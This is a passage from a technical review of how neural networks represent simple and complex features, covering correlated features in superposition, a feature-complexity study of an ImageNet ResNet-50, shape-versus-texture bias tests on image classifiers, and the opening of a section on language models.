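Overlap also allows smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length close to one for every word, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. If the network instead projects the words onto the $m$ directions in which the data vary most, the squared weights add up to only $m$, for example 200. Tight compression and weight decay should therefore favour overlap. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clusters at $m=200$. The clusters faded at $m=800$ but returned when Prieto and colleagues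 added weight decay.

The months formed a circle in calendar order, matching their correlations in the text, where January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Clusters and circles also appeared with a second collection of internet text, and in a two-layer transformer trained to report which words had already occurred. A network trained to compare the locations of American cities arranged them like a map even though its training data contained no correlations between cities, so such shapes can also have other sources.

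These results change several conclusions from toy models with independent features. In the narrow layers studied by Guo and colleagues, the model represented some features and dropped the rest. In real text, however, how well the autoencoder reconstructs a rare word can depend largely on context. Given "Beatles" alone, it barely reconstructed the word, but in real passages it captured more than half of the word's variance. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word.

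The same network also represented different words by different mechanisms. At $m=800$, a linear decoder could recover at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that level, and more than half of the vocabulary did not reach it with either decoder. Even poorly reconstructed words appeared in clusters with related ones, so a feature's closeness to related features in a plot is weak evidence that a network represents it accurately.

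The relation between frequency and amplitude may also change. In the wide layers that Guo and colleagues studied, common features had slightly smaller amplitudes than rare ones. Prieto and colleagues, however, describe "Christmas" as frequent enough to receive a long direction, while "Beatles" on its own is reconstructed as nearly zero, which suggests a short direction. If this pattern is general, common features would benefit from larger amplitudes as well as from the factor $p(1-p)$.

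Separate regressions are even more misleading when the features' directions overlap. In the example with correlation 0.6, suppose that $u$ and $v$ are 60 degrees apart instead of perpendicular. The share of variance that $f_2$ explains in its own regression rises from 42.4% to 51.2%, while its unique share falls from 6.4% to 5.4%. The ratio of the unique shares remains nine to one.

Correlations can also make representations more consistent between training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between class directions in networks with more classes than dimensions. With uncorrelated inputs, the patterns of angles in different runs had an average correlation of 0.17 to 0.18. With correlations across all the inputs, this rose to between 0.80 and 0.92. If large models trained on natural data repeatedly arrange their features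 the same way, the cause may be correlations in the data rather than the features' difficulty or the order in which the models learn them.

Correlated features can also cause errors in sparse autoencoders. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested them on artificial features with correlations of 0.4 and $-0.4$. When an autoencoder was limited to too few dictionary entries at a time, it mixed correlated features into the same entry, with a positive sign for positive correlations and a negative sign for negative ones. The variance of such an entry would not measure how strongly the model represents any single feature.

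## Measuring the features inside an ImageNet classifier

Nobody specifies the features of a network trained on photographs, so researchers have to find them before comparing them. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from an ImageNet classifier and compared how complex they were, when the network learned them and how much they contributed to its answers. The network tended to learn simple features earlier and rely on them more. Lampinen and colleagues cite these results as compatible with their own. In their 2025 paper, they describe the results as similar biases in larger models and more natural data, and treat them as a reason to think that the biases are general. Lampinen and Hermann worked on both studies, but the studies measured different quantities.

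### Extracting the features

The network was a ResNet-50, which has more than 400 times as many weights as the perceptron in the basic experiment. After 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, it classified 78.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly.

Fel and colleagues extracted the features by dictionary learning, which describes a layer's activity as a sum of directions from a long list. For an image $x$, they approximated the activity at the penultimate layer by

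$$\phi(x)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} z_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is a direction and $z_i(x)$ is the amount of it in the image. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in either. This suits a ResNet, whose units never have negative activity at this layer. The dictionary has ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes, or about five for each of the layer's 2,048 units, to allow for superposition. Fel and colleagues fitted it to all 1.2 million training images at 49 positions per image. When they replaced the activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, more than 99% of the network's predictions stayed the same.

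A feature in this study is one of the numbers $z_i(x)$. Like colour or shape, it is a function of the image, but it comes from the network and the dictionary instead of from an experimenter.

### A complexity score based on layers

Lampinen and colleagues knew which of their features were hard because they had designed the task. For features found inside a network, Fel and colleagues needed a score, and they based it on how early in the network a linear probe can read the feature. Ordinary mutual information would not work for this purpose, because it ignores how difficult information is to extract. Encrypting a photograph preserves all its information, for example, but makes it useless to a simple decoder. They therefore used V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen type of decoder can extract. With linear probes, the complexity of a feature $z$ in a network with $n$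 layers is

$$K(z)=1-\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(z)\,R_\ell^2$$

where $R_\ell^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that a probe can predict from layer $\ell$. Like other probe scores, $R_\ell^2$ can be high for a feature that explains little of the layer's variance.

Here is an invented example with four layers and two features, each with a variance of 1:

| Feature | $R^2$ at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | Complexity |
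|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Whiskers | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A high score means a feature is complex. (One passage next to the paper's formula describes the scale in reverse, but the appendix and the results follow the formula.) In the basic experiment, parity should score higher than the copied digit.

The factor $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is a weakness because it mixes complexity with scale. If the grass feature had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, its complexity would rise from 0.10 to 0.78, above that of whiskers, although probes could read it just as early. Rare features have low variances, so the score could partly measure rarity. Centring and scaling the images does not give every dictionary feature the same variance, although Fel and colleagues expect it to produce variances of around 1, and the scores they observed lay between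 0 and 1. Using $R_\ell^2$ alone would avoid the problem. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a similar problem with measures based on how sensitive a model's output is to its input, which cannot reliably distinguish a complex model from a simple one with large outputs.

A second weakness is that the score depends on the network being studied. Parity is hard for any network that receives separate digits, but a feature counts as "complex" here if it becomes readable late in this particular ResNet-50. The score also assumes that each layer holds its information in the best form for a linear probe, so a feature held in another form looks more complex than it is.

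### Which features are simple

Fel and colleagues grouped the 10,000 features into 150 clusters of similar directions and examined 30 clusters that covered the range of complexity. The simplest responded to colours such as those of grass, sky and sea, to lines, to blurred backgrounds and to watermarks. Clusters of medium complexity included ones for low image quality, trademarks and parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for people in general. The most complex included ones for ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers. Image networks are known to have difficulty tracing thin, branching structures of this kind.

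This order is what one might expect from the images, and other studies support it with measures that do not depend on a network's layers in the same way. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) examined several vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a language model processes words. It took the five images that most activated each unit and scored their visual complexity with a separate model. The average score rose steadily with depth in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, fell slightly and rose again in the last. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports a similar progression in the vision part of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Sparse autoencoders found mostly colours and simple textures in its early layers, objects in the middle and whole scenes near the end.

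These results make it more plausible that a layer-based score captures something general about images. They do not fully validate the score, because a picture's visual complexity differs from the amount of computation a feature requires. For example, a picture of two plain squares is very simple, but whether the squares have the same colour is harder to compute than the colour of either one, because it is a relation between objects. The results also do not show how strongly the last layer represents a colour that an early layer detected.

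### How features reach the last layer

Each block of a ResNet adds its own result to the activity it receives:

$$\phi_{\ell+1}=\phi_\ell+g_\ell(\phi_\ell)$$

The first term is the residual branch, which copies the activity, and the second is the main branch, which computes something new. Fel and colleagues measured how closely the activity in each branch resembled the feature's final value, for the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features. They used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two sets of activity arrange the same images.

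For simple features, the residual branch carried nearly all the information from about the third block on. Complex features developed gradually, with contributions from both branches. Fel and colleagues repeated the analysis with V-information, a different ResNet-50, and a new dictionary, and found the same general pattern.

Part of this result follows from how they chose the features. A feature gets a low complexity score only if early layers already make it readable, and the residual branch contains everything those layers have computed. The score does not guarantee that the main branch carries less information about simple features in later blocks, but the repeated analysis found that it did. The finding also agrees with the earlier theory in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), which describes residual networks whose lower layers learn the simpler parts of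 a function and pass them forward, so that higher layers can build the more complex parts from them.

The small networks show no clear counterpart. Adding residual connections to the perceptrons did not change their bias, and the small ResNet in the single-object task represented shape more strongly than colour. So a feature's route through the network does not determine how much variance it explains at the end, because later blocks can add much more activity than the residual branch copied.

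### Complexity and learning time

To find out when the ResNet-50 learned each of its 10,000 final features, Fel and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the features' final values from the penultimate layer as it was after each epoch. A feature's timing score is 1 minus its average V-information over all epochs, so a high score means the feature became readable late.

More complex features tended to appear later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. The trend was in the same direction in the small networks, where copying came before parity and colour before shape. The relationship is moderate, as complexity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in timing.

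The correlation could also be partly artificial, because both scores depend on the feature's variance. Suppose probes reach an $R^2$ of 0.8 for two features at every layer and after every epoch. If their variances are 1 and 0.5, the first feature gets 0.2 on both scores and the second gets 0.6 on both. The second appears to be more complex and learned later, although the two became readable at the same depth and time.

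Working backwards from the finished network also misses any feature that the network learned early and later abandoned. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) suggests that this happens. It trained a version of CLIP whose internal features are sparse enough to inspect directly, examined them at five points between 1% and 100% of training, and found that some changed meaning completely. The correlation would understate how much simple features dominated the ResNet-50's early training if many of the abandoned features were simple, and overstate it if many were complex.

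Studies that define complexity by the data provide separate evidence for the same learning order. One can describe an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) found that networks learn from amplitudes first and phases later. In its theoretical model, amplitudes correspond to simple statistics of pixel pairs, and phases to statistics of more pixels at once.

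Even if simple features come first, simplicity may not be the cause. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how networks change during training, raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in natural data. Lampinen and colleagues were able to separate these explanations by making easy and hard features equally common. In ImageNet, grass and sky are probably much more common than insect legs, so the ResNet-50 results fit either explanation.

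### Complexity and importance

The result most often taken as a sign of a representation bias concerns each feature's importance. At the penultimate layer, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the activity, so it is also approximately a weighted sum of the features. If the class score gives feature $i$ a weight of $w_i$, then Fel and colleagues define its importance as the average size of its contribution:

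$$\Gamma_i=\mathbb{E}\,\lvert w_i z_i\rvert$$

Because importance is measured as an absolute value, a feature can be important by counting against a class. Many features had this inhibitory role, and most of them were simple.

After the first epoch, the complexity of ResNet-50's features had no clear relationship to their importance. After 90 epochs, the more complex features were generally less important. In the perceptron, by contrast, the easy feature explained more variance from the beginning. However, importance and explained variance are different measures, and ResNet-50's features were simpler on average early in training, which may have left too little variation in complexity for a relationship to show.

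Complex features still mattered collectively. When Fel and colleagues removed them step by step, starting with the most complex, the network's accuracy fell noticeably. They call these "support features", meaning a large group of features that each have little importance. The weakly represented parity also affected the output, but it was a single feature with its own output.

Animal features are an exception to the averages. They tended to be complex, probably because ImageNet requires fine distinctions between similar animals, yet Fel and colleagues also describe them as among the features that drive classification.

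A feature's prevalence directly affects its importance, because the average includes images where the feature is absent. Suppose a sky feature occurs in 10% of images and contributes 0.5 to a class score when present, while a whisker feature occurs in 0.1% of images and contributes 10. Their importances are 0.05 and 0.01. The whisker feature is one-fifth as important by this measure, although its effect is twenty times as large where it occurs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence influences importance and refer to the controlled experiments of Lampinen and colleagues for a closer examination. Lampinen and colleagues in turn refer to the ImageNet study for evidence from realistic data. Neither study controls prevalence in a network trained on photographs.

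The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The ResNet-50 might rely more on some features because they are simple to compute, or it might compute the features it relies on most in earlier layers, which would lower their complexity scores. The small-network experiments avoid this ambiguity because training cannot change how difficult parity is.

### Important features in earlier layers

Fel and colleagues report evidence for the second possibility. They extracted a new set of 10,000 features after every epoch and found that average complexity rose quickly at first, then levelled off. Among the most important 1% of features, however, complexity fell during training. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling in layers closer to the input, where later layers can build on them.

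But each epoch has its own dictionary, so the top 1% of features after epoch 10 may differ from the top 1% after epoch 90. The average could fall because individual features moved to earlier layers, or because features that were always simple became more important and replaced complex ones. The second explanation fits the finding that the link between simplicity and importance appeared only during training. Fel and colleagues also note that early in training, layers do not yet encode information in the best form for a linear probe, which makes some features look more complex than they need to be.

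Following individual features would help distinguish these explanations. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features in another architecture. They trained ViT-Tiny, a small 12-layer vision transformer, on ImageNet for 300 epochs, reaching 72.55% accuracy. They then trained sparse autoencoders on its activity at many combinations of layer and epoch. They looked for the same feature in other layers or epochs by finding activity that ranked the images in a similar order. They counted a feature as migrating if the layers where it was most detectable shifted by more than one layer on average.

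Features migrated towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones. No more than about 4% of the features from any starting point moved deeper. Most migration happened early in training. Where migration was strongest, features moved by about 2.5 layers on average. A second transformer, trained on images sorted into ten broad classes, showed similar patterns overall.

These results support the idea that individual features can move towards the input, and Järve and colleagues consider them consistent with the ResNet-50 study. The researchers did not measure how important each feature was, so it is still unknown whether important features move more than others. Class-specific features, which respond mainly to one class, did not move noticeably differently from the rest.

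Järve and colleagues also found that class-specific features became more common during training, rising from about 8% of the active features examined in the first epoch to 33% in the last. This fits a progression from general to specialised features, although a class-specific feature is not necessarily hard to compute. The study used one training run for each dataset, and its autoencoders may have missed features at some layers or epochs. ViT-Tiny is smaller than ResNet-50, so its results extend the evidence to a new architecture but not to a larger scale.

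A feature computed in an earlier layer is not necessarily represented more strongly in the last layer. Järve and colleagues quote Yun and colleagues' observation that, in the language model BERT, residual connections carry early features to the last layer with gradually decreasing weight as more features are added. If that also holds in image networks, computing a feature earlier could reduce its share of the variance in the last layer.

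### Importance and variance explained

The importance that Fel and colleagues measured can rank features differently from variance explained, even in the same network. In the worked example with amplitudes of 3 and 1, if a class score gives $f_1$ a weight of 1 and $f_2$ a weight of 3, each feature contributes either 3 or $-3$ to the score. The two features are then equally important, although $f_1$ explains nine times as much variance. The importance measure would miss the kind of bias found in the perceptron. If two features had equal amplitudes but different weights, the measure could also show a bias where variance explained shows none.

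A feature's importance can even change while the representation stays fixed. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They compared which of these features linear classifiers used to recognise objects, divide an image into regions and estimate distance. The three tasks relied on different features, often with little overlap, and object recognition used the most. Every feature explained the same variance in all three cases because the network was the same.

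The lower importance of complex features is still weak evidence that they have lower variance. A feature's contribution is its weight times the size of its activity, so if the weights do not depend on complexity, less important features must have less activity. Fel and colleagues did not report weights and activity separately, but their dictionary would allow this if the calculation accounted for correlations between features.

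But even a difference in variance would not establish a representation bias, because the classifier has no outputs for grass or whiskers, and the two features differ in how useful they are for the classes it does predict. More activity may be warranted for a feature that helps with many classes than for one that separates two breeds of cat. A feature's usefulness also depends on its correlations with other features. If a network can recognise a cat from its ears, whiskers are less useful to it, however well it computes the whisker feature.

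The dictionary also limits the comparison, because Fel and colleagues fitted it to minimise squared error, which favours features with high variance, as sparse autoencoders do. If complex features are weakly represented, the weakest of them may be missing from the 10,000. The 99% agreement in predictions shows that the dictionary kept most of what determines the chosen class, but it could still have lost some features, since a network can often identify the class from those that remain.

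Other dictionaries might yield other features. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same DINOv2 activity and found that they recovered different concepts. *Into the Rabbit Hull* notes that training the same kind of simple sparse autoencoder twice gives inconsistent features. Its own, more stable dictionary reconstructed just over 88% of the variance in DINOv2's activity. Parity explained only about 5% of the variance in the perceptron, so a feature with a similar share could lie entirely within the nearly 12% that the dictionary left unexplained.

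Some less prominent measurements in the ResNet-50 study come closer to the small-network results. Fel and colleagues switched off 10%, 50% or 90% of the penultimate layer's units and checked how well the remaining activity still matched each feature. The match worsened more for complex features, which suggests that fewer units carry them. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found sparser representations for hard features. But in a second test, Fel and colleagues found no clear relationship between a feature's complexity and how evenly its dictionary direction was spread over the units.

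They also added random noise to the images and found that the values of complex features varied more. The factor $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ in the complexity score probably doesn't explain this, because features with a small scale would score as more complex but vary less under noise. The result resembles the finding that a smaller shift in the perceptron's activity could reverse its output for parity. But noise in an image passes through every layer before it reaches the feature, so complex features might vary more because their computation is fragile, even if the last layer represents them strongly.

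Apart from the repeated analysis of residual connections, all these results come from one ResNet-50 with one training schedule. Fel and colleagues say that the learning rate and weight decay, among other factors, could change them. In the small networks, changing the training method or the images sometimes reversed a bias, so we can't tell from a single classifier how stable the ImageNet pattern is.

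## Behavioural tests of large image classifiers

Researchers can also test a classifier by altering images and recording how its answers change. These tests measure how much the classifier relies on a feature, not how much of the variance in its representations the feature explains. Because they need only a network's outputs, researchers have applied them to far larger models, including one with 22 billion weights. Most of the tests compare shape with texture, a repeating surface pattern such as fur. In the synthetic pictures described earlier, ResNet-18 represented shape more strongly than texture when there was one object and less strongly when there were three, so those experiments give no clear prediction for photographs.

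### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared the two features by making them disagree. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. A network that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. The test has 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories. If a network names the shape's category $n_s$ times and the texture's category $n_t$ times, then

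$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet all preferred texture, with shape biases of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The shape bias score ignores the many images that a network assigns to neither the shape's category nor the texture's. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) repeated the test in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, their ResNet-50 classified 11.7% of images by shape and 48.4% by texture. This gives a shape bias of 19.5%, which leaves out the remaining 40% of images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

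The test measures how often a network prefers texture to shape, but not how strongly. A texture preference of about 80% therefore does not mean that texture counts four times as much as shape. Suppose a network gives the texture's category an average score of 10.8 and the shape's category 10, and the difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 1. If the difference is normally distributed, the network prefers texture in 79% of images, although the average score for texture is only 8% higher.

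### How training changes the preference

ImageNet may encourage networks to use texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. The networks' top five predictions included the correct class for 70% of ImageNet images. The researchers also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When trained and tested on these images, the patch-based networks had a top-five accuracy of only 10%, compared with 79% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on the repainted images also raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

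Hermann and colleagues obtained a smaller shift with changes that were less artificial. Standard training uses random crops of each photograph, which can cut away much of an object's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series of runs, they kept random crops but made them larger, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. The shape bias rose to 62.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

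AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned shape at least as easily as texture when trained directly on images with conflicting shapes and textures, with shape as the target in some runs and texture in others. The preference for texture therefore comes more from ImageNet and the way networks train on it than from a general difficulty in learning shape.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to inferring reliance from a forced choice between two features. A network may follow texture in a conflicting image because the texture is conspicuous there, even if it depends more on shape in ordinary photographs. They also found three faults in the images and procedure:

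- The "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline.
- It fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage like that of the larger object in the experiments on availability.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories as silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

They instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling them, using a 3-by-3 grid for global shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories under these conditions. The people chose from written category names instead of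 icons.

The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design, ViT is a vision transformer, and the CLIP model is a vision transformer trained on images with captions.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
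| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was reduced. Modern training, which ran longer and used more varied image alterations, more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture retained when local shape was disrupted. The vision transformer performed much like this better-trained ResNet, so its architecture gave it no clear advantage. CLIP's results were closest to people's. The EfficientNet was as dependent on local shape as the basic ResNet-50, even though it had been trained on 300 million additional images.

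Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew these edges onto the unshuffled image. With a 4-by-4 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 81% of its original level, compared with 55% for shuffling. Some of the apparent reliance on local shape may therefore be sensitivity to the lines, although the lines also slightly interrupt the object's real edges.

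Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 retained on average 62% of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, which have distinctive surface patterns.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on several datasets of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images, and found that the networks relied on different features in each field. For everyday photographs, disrupting shape hurt performance most. Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Texture mattered most for the satellite images, where fields and residential areas often look like repeating patterns.

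The comparison is not quite even, because the networks for everyday photographs had usually trained on ImageNet first, while the others started from random weights. Networks for both everyday photographs and satellite images were less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour when they had trained on ImageNet first, but the broad differences between fields remained. A preference measured on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to which features the same architecture will use on other kinds of image.

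### What remains of the texture-bias claim

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias, but their method removes much more shape than texture. By their measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of an image's shape information, while the bilateral filter left 52% of its texture information. This difference could partly explain why accuracy fell more when shape was removed.

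*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) corrects for this by comparing alterations that remove similar amounts of information about an image's category. It uses blur to suppress texture and a grid distortion to suppress shape. All five convolutional networks tested retained less accuracy under blur than under the distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture after all. But blur also damages shape. Burgert and colleagues found that one form of blur left 35% of the texture information and 66% of the shape information. Even when the two alterations remove similar amounts of category information, the drop in accuracy under blur may not come only from the loss of texture.

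Kim and colleagues found that people often disagreed about which textures the original cue-conflict images contained, and built a new set with clearer shapes and textures from 20 categories. Their score also depends on how highly a network ranks the correct answer among all possible answers. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images. They chose categories and images so that both features would be easy to recognise, which makes the nearly even result less surprising.

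The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training depend heavily on small-scale structure, whether it is called texture or local shape, and make relatively little use of how an object's parts fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it names both correctly, which guessing achieves in less than 2% of pairs. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and networks limited to small patches scored between 1% and 6%.

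Changes in training can reverse a single architecture's texture bias, even on the original cue-conflict test. This does not fit the stronger claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture.

### Larger models and more data

The largest model tested strongly preferred shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% on the cue-conflict test, where most models had scored between 20% and 30%. The model had trained on about four billion images before a final round of training on ImageNet. It differed from most earlier models in both size and data, so it is unclear from this result which produced the preference.

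A network does not need to be very large to have a strong shape bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on 1.5 million images that imitated the development of human sight. The images began blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, and became clearer during training. This raised the network's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90, higher than that of any other model they tested, including much larger ones. A milder version of the training produced a shape bias of 0.70 and slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. Most of the effect came from the changes in contrast, which alone raised the shape bias to 0.73, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41.

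A high shape bias does not guarantee that a network recognises whole shapes. Doshi and colleagues found that training on repainted images increased the shape bias but hardly changed the score on rearranged pieces. When Lu and colleagues tested networks on abstract shapes hidden in scenes, a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images recognised 14.3% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36.2% for their best network. The shape bias can rise because a network gets worse at using texture, even if it hardly improves at using shape.

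Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models on the rearranged pieces. The best were vision transformers trained either without labels, such as DINOv2, or on images with captions. The most useful comparison is between two transformers with the same design, about the same size and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. The one trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, trained on images with captions, scored 77.8%. The gap must come from differences in training, such as the captions or the choice of images.

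Image classifiers can become more sensitive to both shape and texture as they improve. Kim and colleagues compared three OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP all trained on the same two billion images. The more accurate models were more sensitive to both features. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the researchers found the same relationship among 32 ResNet-50s trained with different methods.

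### Low and high spatial frequencies

Another way to compare models avoids having to define shape and texture. Of the waves that make up an image, the broad ones (low spatial frequencies) describe gradual changes and the narrow ones (high frequencies) describe fine detail. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, compared over 150 models by the frequencies they use. They first computed heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced each model's answer. If $\bar E(\omega)$ is the share of a heatmap's energy at frequency $\omega$, the model's reliance on high frequencies is the average over many images of

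$$\Lambda=\sum_\omega \omega\,\bar E(\omega)$$

For example, a heatmap with half its energy at frequency 2 and half at frequency 10 scores 6. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet had lower scores, and transformers tended to score lower than convolutional networks of the same accuracy.

The score describes the frequencies in the heatmap, which may differ from those the model uses in the image. A smooth heatmap could cover an animal's whole body even if the model was responding to the fine pattern of its fur. Garity and colleagues' second experiment is more direct because it changes the image. They swapped the phases of two images, which determine where the waves line up, and recorded how often a model's answer matched the image that supplied the phases. More accurate models gave the answer matching the phases more often, but even the best reached about half of human performance. Models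 that did well on this test also tended to have a higher shape bias.

Networks learn to use phases later than amplitudes, so the better models seem to make more use of a feature that is harder to learn. But the 150 models differ in architecture, data and training, so the trend is not evidence that size alone changes which frequencies a model uses.

### What behaviour shows about representation

A network can represent a feature well without relying on it to classify images. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on networks that classified cue-conflict images by texture more often than by shape. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified the shape of a conflicting image 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time, so shape was easier to read even though the network used it less. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to read (80.9%), but the probes identified shape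 66.2% of the time, far above the 6.25% expected from guessing. In both networks, shape became harder to read closer to the output. These scores do not measure how much variance either feature explained.

A network can also rely on a feature that explains little of the variance in its representations, as with parity in the basic experiment. Local shape could therefore explain either a large or a small share of the variance in ResNet-50's representations, even though disrupting it sharply reduced the model's accuracy.

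A small loss of accuracy is ambiguous too. If shape and texture are each sufficient to identify an object, a network that uses both may lose no accuracy when either one is removed. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled photographs on a 3-by-3 grid. This doesn't show that people ignore the arrangement of an object's parts, because the pieces contained enough other clues to identify the object.

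Doshi and colleagues came closer to measuring representation strength by comparing the activity that different images produced. They used cosine similarity, which depends on the amplitudes of features. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images, images made of the same pieces produced similar activity even if they showed different animals. By the last layers, sharing pieces made almost no difference, and images of the same animal produced the most similar activity. In ResNet-50, images made of the same pieces produced the most similar activity at every layer.

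The arrangement of parts therefore seems to influence the final representation more in EVA-CLIP than in ResNet-50. This may partly reflect what each model has to output, since a model trained to match images with captions benefits from grouping pictures of the same animal. But the DINOv2 models, which were trained without labels or captions, showed a similar relationship. Those that scored higher on the rearranged pieces also grouped images more by category and less by shared pieces.

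## What has been measured inside language models

The evidence from language models is indirect, because no published study appears to have repeated the controlled comparison in a pretrained one. Such a study would take several features that play the same role in the model and that the model computes equally well, and compare how much variance each explains. There is so much research on the inside of language models that one could have gone unnoticed. But when Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2025 that representation biases are general, the only study of larger models they cited was the one on ImageNet.

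### Why the comparison is hard to repeat

Unlike the networks trained on artificial tasks, a language model outputs only a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and nobody has a list of the features it computes to produce those probabilities. Researchers can choose a feature, such as tense, and check whether a probe can read it. Even if the probe can, the model may not compute tense as a separate feature, or as reliably as the feature they want to compare it with.

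The chosen features will also correlate with other features. Past-tense sentences are more likely to contain the word "yesterday" and to belong to a story, so a regression on tense picks up variance from both. Computing each feature's unique share of the variance removes this problem only for the features included in the regression, and nobody knows which features to include.

Even two independent features would rarely be equally useful for predicting text. Whether a sentence's subject is plural mainly affects the next verb, while an open quotation can affect pronouns, tense and punctuation until it closes. If the quotation feature explained more of the variance in a model's representations, that might be because it helps to predict more words.

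Recent studies of known features often measure something other than representation bias. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion weights. They chose features in advance, such as whether a sentence is grammatical and how pleasant a word is, and looked for the single unit that correlated best with each. These correlations were stronger for the model's own units than after a random rotation of the coordinates, so individual units carry some meaning. But a rotation changes neither a layer's total variance nor the part that a feature explains, so this result is not evidence for or against representation bias.

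### Words and grammatical classes

The nearest thing to a breakdown of variance comes from Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*. They studied words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. For each word $i$ and class $c$, they averaged the model's activity over all the sentences in which the word had that class, and split the average into four parts:

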